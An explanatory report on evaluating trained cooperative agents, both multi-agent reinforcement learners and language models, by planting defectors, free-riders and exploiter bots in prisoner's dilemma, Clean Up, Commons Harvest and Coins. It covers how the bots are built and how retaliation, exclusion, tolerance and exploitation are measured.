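# Testing trained cooperative agents with planted defectors and free-riders

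## Social dilemmas and the reason for adding a defector

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents share an environment and each learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Much of its research on cooperation uses games in which the agents' interests partly conflict. The group does best if everyone contributes or shows restraint, but each agent would rather leave that to the others. Some training methods produce groups that almost always cooperate. To find out what such a group would do if a member stopped cooperating, researchers add a player built to defect or to free-ride on the others' efforts, and watch how the trained agents respond. This player is usually called a planted co-player, or bot.

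### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by defecting whatever the others do, at least in the short run, yet all do better if all cooperate. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which describes a suite of multi-agent test games from DeepMind, sets the payoffs as follows, with the row player's points first.

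| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player facing a cooperator earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. A player facing a defector earns 1 point by defecting and none by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other would also earn them less than mutual cooperation, because a round with one defector yields 5 points between the two players and a round of mutual cooperation yields 6.

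In an earlier version of the suite, presented in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), a player who defected on a cooperator received 4 points. With that payoff, the game can be read simply: each player starts the round with 1 point and can cooperate by giving up that point so that the partner gains 3. Raising the 4 to a 5 increases the reward for exploiting a cooperator but leaves the other payoffs unchanged.

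Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, call the two motives for defecting here greed and fear. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator (5 points instead of 3), and fear is the loss from being exploited (0 points instead of the 1 from mutual defection). Their definition of a social dilemma is wider than the one above because it includes games with only one of these motives; the prisoner's dilemma has both. An agent that faces a committed defector has only the fear motive, because it has nobody to exploit. The most it can do for itself is stop cooperating, which gains it 1 point a round with these payoffs.

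### Public goods and common-pool resources

In a game with more players and a map to move around on, agents move, gather things and fire beams at each other, and they cooperate or defect through a pattern of such actions rather than a single choice. Researchers call these games sequential social dilemmas. Hughes and colleagues divide them by whether cooperation requires a personal sacrifice or restraint.

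A public good is something that somebody must contribute to provide or maintain, but that everybody can use, including people who contribute nothing. One person's use leaves no less for others. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) gives communal irrigation systems and climate change mitigation as examples. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or groundwater, is also open to everybody, but whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. Cooperating in this case means not depleting the resource.

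Two gridworlds (games on a flat map of square cells) have become the usual examples. In Clean Up, which Hughes and colleagues introduced as a public goods game, agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect from a field. Waste builds up in a separate body of water and slows the growth of apples, which stops entirely past a certain level. An episode starts just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans. Cleaning earns no points and takes time away from collecting apples, so each agent earns more by staying in the field while others clean. But if they all stay there, no apples grow and none of them earns anything.

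Commons Harvest poses the opposite problem. The apples are already there, and the agents must decide how many to leave. In the version that Leibo and colleagues describe, an eaten apple grows back with a probability per step of 2.5% if at least three other apples remain nearby, 0.5% if two remain, 0.1% if one remains, and zero if none remain, so a bare patch stays bare. An agent alone on the map has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but when other agents are present it has good reason to take it earlier, because one of them may take it first.

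The term free-rider covers both an agent in Clean Up that eats but never cleans and an agent in Commons Harvest that eats without restraint. The neglected river in Clean Up can recover if other agents clean it, but a single careless harvester in Commons Harvest can permanently destroy a patch, however restrained its neighbours are.

To check that the games were social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to defect in Clean Up by removing their ability to clean, and forced some to cooperate in Harvest by barring them from picking apples where few were left. They then trained the groups and compared what one agent earned as a cooperator and as a defector for each number of cooperators among the others. Both games showed the pattern of a social dilemma. The tests covered in this report instead use a free-rider to measure the agents, in a game that is already known.

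### Policies, returns and self-play

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent has observed so far to a probability for each available action. After every step, the environment gives the agent a number called its reward. The return is the total reward the agent can expect over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise it.

In self-play, agents learn only by playing against copies of themselves or other agents trained alongside them. This is convenient because it needs no outside opponents, but in social dilemmas it tends to produce poor outcomes when every agent pursues its own return. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train language models from several families on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games, and all of them settled into greedy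 play. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in much smaller networks playing a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, while agents that spent half of their episodes against randomly drawn fixed strategies learned to cooperate.

When a group does cooperate, it is therefore usually because of something its designers added. They may have supplied more varied partners, as Weis and colleagues did, or changed the agents' rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, got two agents to cooperate by rewarding each with the sum of both agents' points. Hughes and colleagues lowered the reward of some agents when they earned more than the others, and of other agents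 when they earned less. The first change can sustain cooperation without any punishment, while agents given the second sustain it by punishing defectors. There is no reason to expect all these additions to produce the same policy, even where the resulting play looks equally peaceful.

### Why cooperative play hides the differences

Three simple policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma differ in how they respond to defection. One always cooperates. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects in every later round.

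When any two of these policies, alike or different, play each other for ten rounds, both cooperate throughout and each earns 30 points. Both open with cooperation, so neither ever has a defection to respond to. An observer with the complete transcript could not tell which policy was which, however many rounds were played. Lerer and Peysakhovich make the general point in terms of states, meaning the situations that can arise in a game: two grim players earn what two unconditional cooperators earn, because their threats apply only in states that their play never reaches.

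Weis and colleagues write each of their fixed strategies as five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The three policies above fit this scheme, with every probability either one (C, cooperate) or zero (D, defect).

| Situation | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | C | C | C |
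| Both cooperated | C | C | C |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | C | D | D |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | C | C | D |
| Both defected | C | D | D |

A record of unbroken cooperation is evidence about only the top two rows. The other three could hold any combination of C and D, so eight different policies of this kind would have produced the same record. Some are strange, such as one that cooperates after being exploited but keeps defecting after mutual defection. For an agent in a gridworld, the table would need a row for every possible history of observations and actions, and training covers only a tiny share of them.

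Real records usually contain a few defections even when the group is cooperative, because learned policies usually leave some chance of a stray action and agents try things out while they learn. The replies to these defections are evidence of how the group treats defectors, but the evidence is weak. An accidental defection is brief, the agent that made it normally goes straight back to cooperating, and the reply may itself be an accident. A group's tolerance of occasional slips is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to a member that never contributes.

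### What a planted defector adds

A planted defector creates the situation missing from the record. Suppose the experimenter pairs each of the three policies, again for ten rounds, first with a bot that always defects and then with a bot that defects only in the third round, whatever the policy does. The totals below use the payoffs given earlier and list the tested policy's points first.

| Policy under test | With any of the three policies | With a constant defector | With a bot that defects once |
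|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30, 30 | 0, 50 | 27, 32 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30, 30 | 9, 14 | 29, 29 |
| Grim trigger | 30, 30 | 9, 14 | 41, 11 |

The constant defector exposes the unconditional cooperator, which keeps cooperating for all ten rounds and earns nothing. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger lose only the first round and then hold the defector to 1 point a round. But these two strategies still score the same, because they differ only in the row of the earlier table where the player has defected and its partner has cooperated, and the constant defector never cooperates.

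A bot that defects only once reveals the difference between tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Tit-for-tat defects once in return and then goes back to cooperating, so the two players finish level. Grim trigger defects for the remaining seven rounds, even though the bot keeps cooperating. It scores 41 points because the bot doesn't react to how it is treated, and a partner that could respond would probably have kept that score lower. A defector test is therefore informative only about the situations its defector creates, so an experimenter who wants to know whether agents forgive has to plant a co-player that defects and then returns to cooperation.

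Agents that seldom met defection in training also had little chance to learn how to respond to it. Leibo and colleagues use this to explain why some of their agents, trained on the group's average reward, did well with each other but poorly with unfamiliar players in two of the suite's games. In their account, the agents had learned only to cooperate during self-play, so defectors could exploit them.

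When the defector arrives, the trained agents may retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma this means defecting in return; in many gridworlds an agent can also fire a beam that fines another player or temporarily removes it from the game. They may exclude the defector by refusing to deal with it or by guarding the resource. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which agents that could choose their partners learned to seek out cooperators and to avoid defectors or retaliate against them. The agents may also tolerate the defector, carrying on much as before with a loss they can bear.

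A defector may exploit cooperative agents. Piche and colleagues trained language models in a bargaining game, and some learned to maximise the two players' combined reward. With each other, these models averaged 49.9 points a round, close to the most the game allows. When they were paired with models that had learned to be greedy, their average fell to 17.5, while the greedy models averaged 50.6.

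A group that treats every defector the same way can gradually go from tolerating defectors to being exploited by them as their number grows. In Clean Up, a group may lose little by tolerating one free-rider as long as enough of the others clean. If it also tolerates each additional free-rider, the waste eventually passes the level at which apples stop growing, and then the free-riders get none either.

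## Kinds of planted co-player and how they are built

Each planted co-player creates only certain situations, so experimenters choose one to suit their question. Most of them belong to one of seven kinds.

| Kind | Behaviour | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defector | Always defects | Do the agents stop cooperating with a player that never cooperates? |
| Free-rider | Uses a shared good without contributing or showing restraint | Can the agents keep the good going, and do they keep the free-rider away from it? |
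| Pure cooperator | Always cooperates | Do the agents exploit a partner that never hits back? |
| Threshold reciprocator | Cooperates while others cooperate enough | Do the agents do their share when a partner's help depends on it? |
| Grim reciprocator | Cooperates until it has met one, two or three defections, then defects for good | Do the agents avoid testing how much they can get away with? |
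| Reforming defector | Defects until a partner punishes it, then cooperates conditionally | Do the agents punish, and do they make peace afterwards? |
| Adaptive exploiter | Learns whatever pays best against the agents under test | How much can a determined opponent take from them? |

Melting Pot contains examples of every kind except the adaptive exploiter.

### Co-players that never change

Coins, a two-player gridworld in the suite, has simple versions of the unconditional defector and the pure cooperator. Coins of two colours appear around a room, and each player is assigned one colour. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The cooperator collects only coins of its own colour, and the defector collects every coin it can.

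In a larger group, planted defectors can also show whether agents tell players apart. One Melting Pot test puts two defectors among six trained agents in an eight-player prisoner's dilemma. Agapiou and colleagues recommend that the six defect against the two newcomers and keep cooperating with each other. An agent that defects against everyone responds to the defectors but also harms its own group.

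Free-riders put a different kind of pressure on a group because the others have to do the work they skip. In one Clean Up test, three of the seven players eat apples and never clean. The four trained agents can still do well if they all clean at the same time, because apples then grow faster than the free-riders can eat them, and some are left when the cleaners return to the field.

The pure cooperator serves mainly as a comparison. An agent that defects against a defector may be responding to it or may defect against everyone, and testing the agent with a partner that always cooperates distinguishes the two. Designers can also mix cooperators and defectors to test whether an agent chooses good partners. In Boat Race, players cross a river in pairs, and a single trained agent joins five bots, only one of which rows cooperatively. The eight races give the agent time to try all five partners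 and then stay with the cooperative one.

Some bots look like free-riders only for a while. In Clean Up, one group of bots eats for 200 steps, cleans for 200, and repeats. Agents that punish anyone they see eating during the first 200 steps may spend effort on players that were about to clean anyway.

### Co-players that respond

A reciprocator's cooperation depends on what others do. In Clean Up, the standard reciprocator cleans when at least two other players are cleaning, while a "suspicious" one waits for three. The suite's first release set these thresholds at one and two, so scores from the two releases are not directly comparable. These bots respond to how many players are cleaning, regardless of who they are. Once five suspicious reciprocators have started cleaning, they keep each other cleaning, and a visitor can stop contributing without losing their help.

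Grim reciprocators follow the grim trigger rule described earlier, but some overlook one or two defections first. A visitor cannot tell which kind it has met. A single defection has no later effect on a two-strike bot, but it ends a one-strike bot's cooperation for the rest of the episode. Agapiou and colleagues therefore advise cooperating with both.

A grim bot may also retaliate against the wrong player. Leibo and colleagues write that in the first release, a triggered bot defected against all its later partners, whoever had provoked it. Those partners were mostly other grim bots, which then did the same, and soon the whole background group was defecting. A visitor could learn from this that defecting lowers its reward, but not that any bot was singling it out for punishment.

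The reforming defector appears in the two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. It begins by defecting, and if its partner defects in return, it switches to tit-for-tat. A second version still defects occasionally after switching, so its partner must tolerate these lapses. At the start, an agent cannot tell either version from a bot that always defects.

### Why a fixed defector cannot be deterred

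In Clean Up, a player hit by the zapping beam leaves the game for 50 steps, so zapping any free-rider protects some apples. But people usually punish to change what someone does next, and an unconditional defector keeps defecting however its partners treat it. A test with such a bot can show whether the agents protect themselves or remove a nuisance. To find out whether their punishment works as an incentive, the experimenter needs a co-player that behaves better after being punished.

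The difference can reverse the ranking of policies. For example, one simplified reforming bot defects until its partner defects once, then switches to tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation. Against this bot, four policies earn the following totals over ten rounds with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier.

| Policy under test | With a constant defector | With the reforming bot |
|---|---|---|
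| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 21 |
| Grim trigger | 9 | 13 |
| Defect once in reply, then always cooperate | 1 | 25 |

The last policy is nearly the worst against the constant defector, because it resumes cooperating with a player that still defects. It is the best of the four against the reforming bot, because one punishment leads to eight rounds of mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat also reforms the bot, but it answers the bot's last defection by defecting in the round when the bot starts cooperating, and from then on the two take turns exploiting each other. Grim trigger reforms the bot too, but it keeps defecting, so mutual cooperation never follows.

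An adaptive exploiter can also be deterred. Unlike the reforming bot, which changes its behaviour during play by following a rule its designer fixed beforehand, the exploiter changes its policy through training. The experimenter freezes the agents under test and trains a new agent against them, using its own points as the reward. If the frozen agents punish defection enough to make it unprofitable, the new agent should learn to cooperate. Otherwise, it should learn to defect as much as they allow.

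An adaptive exploiter, as the term is used here, trains against the agents being tested. The amount it earns gives a minimum estimate of how exploitable they are, because a better learner might find a weakness that it missed. Leibo and colleagues saw learners fail in this way in some competitive games, where agents trained against a fixed set of strong opponents did not learn to beat them. They called these agents "exploiters" too, but trained them against Melting Pot's own bots to estimate how high a score was possible.

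### Specification, training and quality control

Tit-for-tat takes one line of code when the only moves are "cooperate" and "defect". *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) points out that the strategy does not transfer easily to settings where cooperating and defecting are spread over time and space. A reciprocator in Clean Up has to walk to the river, aim its cleaning beam, find its way back to the apples, and work out whether the others are doing their part. Melting Pot therefore uses reinforcement learning to train most of this behaviour, in three steps.

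The first is specification, in which a designer decides what the bot should do and looks for a reward that will teach it. The game software reports events such as one player zapping another or eating an apple, and can include who was involved and where. The designer can teach the bot directly by attaching rewards to these events. The agents under test have a harder job because they learn only from the pixels they see and the points they score.

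The designers then train each bot with partners that are likely to resemble the unfamiliar agents it will meet, so that it behaves as intended among them. In a rock-paper-scissors game, for example, they trained specialists in each of the three choices alongside "free" bots that received only the ordinary points. The free bots gave the specialists experience of players that were simply trying to win, and usually did not appear in the final tests.

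For quality control, the designers run 10 to 30 episodes in which each candidate plays with other fixed bots, some from its own training group and some not. They reject a bot if it was trained to bring about a certain event and doesn't. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the same three steps for the bots in a public competition, whose final round used 51 test scenarios that the entrants had not seen.

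This check will catch a bot that has learned the wrong thing altogether, but it can miss an occasional fault. If a bot misbehaves in one episode out of 20, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is about 60% over ten episodes and about 21% over 30. The check also uses other bots as partners, so it can miss a fault that appears only with the agents under test.

### Pseudo-rewards

A pseudo-reward is a bonus or penalty that a designer adds to the game's own scoring during training. The "pacifists" in Commons Harvest, for example, received a penalty each time they used the zapping beam, and they learned never to use it. They needed no pseudo-reward for overharvesting, because they earned points only by eating apples, and self-interested agents trained on this game generally strip the patches bare.

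For the companion test, Agapiou and colleagues wanted greedy harvesters that would fight. They gave these bots no pseudo-reward but trained them alongside others that earned a bonus for zapping. The bots became quick to zap and good at dodging, though only apples earned them points. Each test adds two bots to a group of five trained agents, with fighters in one test and pacifists in the other. Both pairs overharvest, so comparing the tests helps to show whether a group that fails to protect its apples has trouble with free-riders in general or only with those that zap back.

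A pseudo-reward can also produce behaviour that looks more sophisticated than it is. In another version of Commons Harvest, the apples are in rooms with two entrances, and two players must each guard one entrance and trust the other not to overharvest. Leibo and colleagues did not know how to train agents to trust each other like this, so they penalised their bots for stepping on invisible tiles along the middle of the room. The bots learned to treat this line as a wall, and so behaved towards a partner on the other side as if they trusted it. Each bot stayed on its own side, guarded its entrance and harvested sustainably, as self-interested agents learn to do when they have a defensible patch to themselves.

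### Puppets and the Coins reciprocators

Rewards of this kind work well for a bot that should always do the same thing, but are less convenient for one that should clean under one condition and eat under another. For these cases the designers use a "puppet", their term for a trained network combined with a short program.

They first choose a few goals, each tied to an event in the game, such as cleaning the river or eating an apple. The network receives the current goal as an extra input alongside its view of the map. During training, the goal changes at random intervals, and the network earns a reward for following whichever goal is active. After training, it can carry out any of the goals on request and switch between them mid-episode.

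Inside the network, the goal controls a mixture of several learned policies. If x is what the bot has observed, a is a possible action and e is the network's internal representation of the goal, the probability of taking that action is

π(a | x) = Σ α_z(e) π_z(a | x),

where the sum runs over the component policies π_z, and the weights α_z are positive and add up to one. Changing the goal changes the weights. The designers do not assign one component to each goal; the network learns which mixture suits which goal.

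The last part is an ordinary Python program that chooses the goal during the test, using rules of the form "if this event happens, activate that behaviour". For the Clean Up reciprocator, the program sets the goal to cleaning when enough other players are cleaning. The network has learned how to clean, but the rule for reciprocating is entirely in the program.

Such a program can specify detailed rules, as the reciprocators in Coins show. The generous bot collects only coins of its own colour until its partner has taken three coins of the bot's colour within any 150 steps. It then collects both colours for 150 steps before cooperating again. The harsh bot defects for 100 steps after its partner takes a single coin of the bot's colour. An episode may last only 300 steps, so taking one coin can make the harsh bot defect for a third of the game.

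Agapiou and colleagues say that an agent does best against either bot by collecting only its own colour. This is sound advice for an agent that doesn't know the threshold, but under the generous rule as written, an agent could take two mismatched coins in every 150 steps without triggering a response. Over 300 steps, it could gain up to 4 points this way, and the bot would lose 8. Testing the same agent with both bots can therefore help show whether it is restrained or takes as many mismatched coins as it can without triggering a response.

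Two further versions punish more severely. After the same number of offences, they first turn spiteful and seek out the partner's coins in preference to their own, for 75 steps in the generous version and 50 in the harsh one. They then defect in the ordinary way for equally long. During the spiteful phase, the bot hurts the partner but also leaves some of its own coins less protected, so this phase is closer to costly punishment than to ceasing to cooperate.

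### Scripted in name, learned in practice

Even in a puppet, the script chooses only the goal, although researchers often call all these bots scripted. A neural network chooses every step, and it may follow the goal imperfectly. For example, Leibo and colleagues describe cooperative bots that "mostly" collect the items that stand for cooperation, and some harvesters that should act sustainably but do not always do so.

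The rules of a game can also prevent a bot from playing a pure strategy. In Melting Pot's version of the prisoner's dilemma, players gather items that represent cooperation or defection, and the mix they carry determines how they play when they meet. In the second release, every player starts with one item of each kind. A defector that gathers five more defection items holds six defection items out of seven, and the game scores it as if it had cooperated one time in seven.

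Small departures like these matter most when the agents or the bots react to single events. Suppose a harsh reciprocator bot in Coins takes one of the agent's coins by mistake, and the agent takes one in return. The bot counts the agent's move as an offence and starts 100 steps of defection. The scores would look the same if the agent had taken a coin first, so the experimenter has to check the recorded moves to see which player started it.

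## Measuring retaliation, exclusion, tolerance and exploitation

A recorded episode shows who did what and in which order, but an observer needs rules for classifying the moves as retaliation, exclusion, tolerance or exploitation. Most of the rules below rely on control episodes, in which a cooperative bot takes the defector's place and nothing else changes.

### Definitions for a recorded episode

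| Response | What the agents do | What the observer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | They lower the defector's reward in a way they would not have done without the defection | How often they do this to the defector and to the cooperative bot |
| Exclusion | They keep the defector away from the resource or refuse it as a partner | How much access the defector and the cooperative bot get |
| Tolerance | They keep cooperating, and their return stays above a floor chosen in advance | Their return and the floor |
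| Exploitation | They keep cooperating although their return has fallen below the floor | Their return and the floor |

One episode can fit several rows. An agent in Clean Up may zap a free-rider and then go back to cleaning, which benefits the free-rider. The hit can count both as retaliation, because the free-rider loses apples, and as exclusion, because it removes the free-rider from the field for a time.

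The experimenter chooses the floor. One option is what each agent would earn if nobody cooperated, which is 10 points over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used so far. An unconditional cooperator earns 0 against a constant defector, which is below this floor, and 27 against a bot that defects once, which is well above it.

### Hard cases in gridworlds

Suppose an agent in Clean Up zaps a free-rider six times in an episode. If it also zaps the cooperative bot six times in the control episode, none of the hits count as retaliation. If it zaps the cooperative bot only twice, about four of the hits are a response to free-riding. This comparison can still mislead, because a free-rider spends the whole episode among the apples while a cooperative bot spends part of it at the river. An agent that fires at random in the field will therefore hit the free-rider more often. Counting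 hits per step that the target spends within range corrects for this difference.

People, too, punish players who have done nothing wrong. In *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, Cheung (2012) let 123 participants pay 1 point to take 3 points from another member of a three-person group. Participants punished lower contributors more heavily, but some low contributors also punished high contributors. They punished people generally rather than singling out high contributors, so an observer who counted only their punishment of free-riders would have mistaken them for defenders of cooperation.

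Exclusion needs the same control. An agent that guards a patch of apples from every other agent keeps the free-rider out, but it is responding to free-riding only if it would let a cooperative bot in. In the standard two-player prisoner's dilemma, exclusion is impossible because neither player can leave. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that in trade, the safe alternative to cooperating is to stop dealing with the partner, which both ends cooperation and excludes the partner.

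The third case is a group that does the free-rider's share of the work. In the Clean Up test with three free-riders, the four trained agents may clean for longer than they would with cooperative partners. The free-riders caused this change, but it raises their reward, so it is not retaliation. Whether it counts as tolerance or exploitation depends on the floor. The floor suggested above works badly here because everybody earns zero if nobody cleans, so the cleaners would count as tolerant even if the free-riders ate nine apples out of ten. A more useful floor would be a share, such as half, of what the agents earn in the control episodes. The observer should also compare the time spent cleaning, since an agent that cleans constantly in both kinds of episode has not taken on extra work.

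### Defection that nobody provoked

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, count a retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma whenever a player defects in the round right after its opponent did. An agent that defects in every round is therefore counted as retaliating every time it has the chance.

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), the model DeepSeek-R1 defected consistently in the prisoner's dilemma whatever its opponent did. Models can also defect in response to a partner's cooperation. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model sentence by sentence as it reasons about round 14 of a game against an opponent that always cooperates. The model's probability of defecting rose sharply once it had identified the opponent's strategy.

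To catch such cases, the observer also has to count the agent's own unprovoked defections. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) pairs a retaliation rate with a "troublemaking" rate. The retaliation rate is the share of an opponent's unprovoked defections that the agent immediately answers with a defection. The troublemaking rate is how often the agent defects when the opponent has just cooperated. Tit-for-tat has a retaliation rate of 100% and a troublemaking rate of zero, while an agent that always defects scores 100% on both. When grim trigger keeps punishing an opponent that has returned to cooperation, each of those defections counts as troublemaking. Measuring troublemaking only against an opponent that never defects avoids this.

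Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, put the comparison into a single number, the conditional cooperation drop:

drop = P(cooperate after both cooperated) − P(cooperate after cooperating while the partner defected)

Tit-for-tat scores 1, and an agent whose cooperation doesn't depend on its partner's last move scores about zero, however often it cooperates. Jung and colleagues tested five small language models against opponents whose probability of cooperating depended on the previous round. Three models trained to reason at length before answering averaged 0.49, and two ordinary instruction-following models averaged −0.07. One of those two, Llama-3.1-8B, scored −0.28, meaning it cooperated more after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

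### Ten rounds with two bots

The next table compares the policies from earlier, plus an agent that always defects. The payoffs are the same, and the tested policy's points again come first. The bot that defects once now does so in the first round, so grim trigger defects against a cooperator for nine rounds instead of seven.

| Policy under test | With a constant defector | With a bot that defects once, then cooperates |
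|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0, 50 | 27, 32 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9, 14 | 29, 29 |
| Grim trigger | 9, 14 | 45, 5 |
| Always defect | 10, 10 | 46, 1 |

As before, only the bot that returns to cooperation distinguishes tit-for-tat from grim trigger. The plain defector scores highest with both bots, although it never responds to their moves. It beats grim trigger by one point each time, because the two policies differ only in the first round. A bot that always cooperates would distinguish grim trigger from the plain defector more clearly, since grim trigger would cooperate throughout and earn 30 points, while the plain defector would earn 50.

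The timing of the defection also affects whether the observer can calculate the conditional cooperation drop. If the bot defects in the first round, grim trigger never reaches a round of mutual cooperation, so its drop is undefined. If the bot waits until the third round to defect, the record contains two rounds of mutual cooperation and the drop is 1. The plain defector's drop is undefined in both cases because it never cooperates.

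In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with a bot that defected in the first round and cooperated for the remaining nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection, which looks like grim trigger. But when the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the bot would do, it defected in all ten rounds, earning as much as it could. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round three. GPT-4's defection in the original game may therefore have been either punishment or the most profitable reply to a partner that seemed unlikely to retaliate.

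To get a longer baseline, Singh and colleagues switched the partner from cooperation to defection in the middle of a game. The models' cooperation rate fell by about 20% at the switch, then slowly recovered. Singh and colleagues describe this as a return to a balanced response, but an agent that resumes cooperating with a constant defector is also letting itself be exploited. An average over the whole game would hide both the fall and the recovery.

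### Safety, performance with one's own kind, and incentive

Lerer and Peysakhovich devised three measures to assess agents they had built to respond to defection. In their notation, S₁(X, Y) is the average reward of a player using policy X when its partner uses policy Y, and S₂(X, Y) is the partner's average reward. C is a policy that always cooperates, and D is one that always defects.

Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D)

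SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X)

IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D)

Safety compares what the policy earns against a defector with what it would have earned by defecting too. SelfMatch is what the policy earns with a copy of itself. IncentC is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the policy than by defecting. The values below are for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Policy | Safety | SelfMatch | IncentC |
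|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −10 | 30 | −20 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1 | 30 | 16 |
| Grim trigger | −1 | 30 | 16 |
| Always defect | 0 | 10 | −10 |

Always defecting has the best safety score, and its weakness appears only when it plays against itself. Always cooperating does well with itself, but it has a negative incentive score because it rewards a partner for defecting. Always defecting has a negative incentive score too, because a partner earns nothing by cooperating with it and at least 1 point a round by defecting. Only tit-for-tat and grim trigger make cooperation the better choice for the partner.

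Those two tie on every measure because none of the matches includes a defector that reforms. Their scores can still differ in a game where cooperation is harder to recognise. In Coins, the grim agents that Lerer and Peysakhovich tested averaged 2 points with each other, while unconditional cooperators averaged 68. The grim agents treated any departure from the cooperative move they expected as a defection, so they punished each other permanently over harmless differences in play.

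Safety is also measured against only one kind of opponent, a partner that always defects. A policy that loses little to that partner might still lose a lot to one that cheats selectively, so Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest an adaptive exploiter as a further test.

### The exploitability rate and the bot's own return

The exploitability rate is the proportion of times that an agent cooperates after its partner has defected. It measures how often the agent leaves itself open to loss, whereas safety measures how much the agent loses. Experimenters usually calculate the rate from games against a constant defector. An unconditional cooperator scores 100%. In a ten-round game, tit-for-tat scores zero if only the nine rounds that follow a defection count, and 10% if the first round counts as well, so experimenters should specify which rounds they include.

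Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, measured exploitability and retaliation rates in ten-round games with Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter language model. They altered the model's internal activity during play to strengthen or weaken particular personality traits. Making it more agreeable raised its median exploitability rate from zero to 0.44 and lowered its median retaliation rate from 1 to 0.25.

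The unaltered model scored like a firm retaliator, but an agent that always defects would have scored the same. Ong and colleagues also measured troublemaking, or unprovoked defection, by pairing the model with a partner that always cooperated. Several of their alterations lowered the median rate to zero, so the unaltered model must have defected without provocation at least some of the time. Part of its apparent retaliation may therefore have been defection that would have happened anyway.

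Researchers also give the same move different names. Singh and colleagues call it a "forgiven defection" when a player cooperates in the round after its opponent defects. By that definition, an agent that always cooperates with a constant defector is perfectly forgiving, while Ong and colleagues would call it perfectly exploitable. Ong and colleagues reserve "forgiveness" for cooperating with a partner that has defected and then cooperated. Their definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word and distinguishes forgiveness from a failure to respond.

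An observer can tell whether a planted player gained by defecting by comparing its return with what a cooperative bot earns in the same position. Against tit-for-tat, a constant defector earns 14 points and a constant cooperator earns 30, so the bot loses 16 points by defecting. Against an unconditional cooperator, it gains 20 by defecting. Agapiou and colleagues rank agents by focal return, which excludes the bots' points, but they propose the bots' average return as a secondary measure, mainly to show whether the trained agents harm others.

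A bot can earn a low return even if no agent punished it. The constant defector earns even less against a plain defector (10 points) than against tit-for-tat. In Commons Harvest, a free-rider may earn few points because it helped strip the patches bare, in which case the trained agents' return will also have fallen. If the agents exclude one free-rider and overlook another, an average over several bots can hide the difference. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring inequality among the bots, which would reveal it.

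### The response schedule

A group that tolerates one free-rider may stop cooperating when there are three. A response schedule records how the agents behave at each level of free-riding, for example with zero, one, two and three free-riders, or with a partner that defects in a growing share of rounds. It shows whether cooperation declines gradually, collapses at a threshold or doesn't change.

The idea comes from the strategy method in experimental economics, which Reinhard Selten described in 1967 in work on markets with only a few firms. Ordinary play shows how participants respond only to the situations that occur, so Selten asked them to state in advance how they would respond to every situation that could occur.

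Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, applied a simplified version to a public good. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. If gᵢ is what person i contributed, that person earned

πᵢ = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

Each contributed token returned 0.4 to the contributor and 1.6 to the whole group. Participants first chose an ordinary contribution. They then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The researchers chose one member of each group at random and calculated the payments from that person's table and the others' ordinary contributions, so every entry could cost the participant money. The group played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

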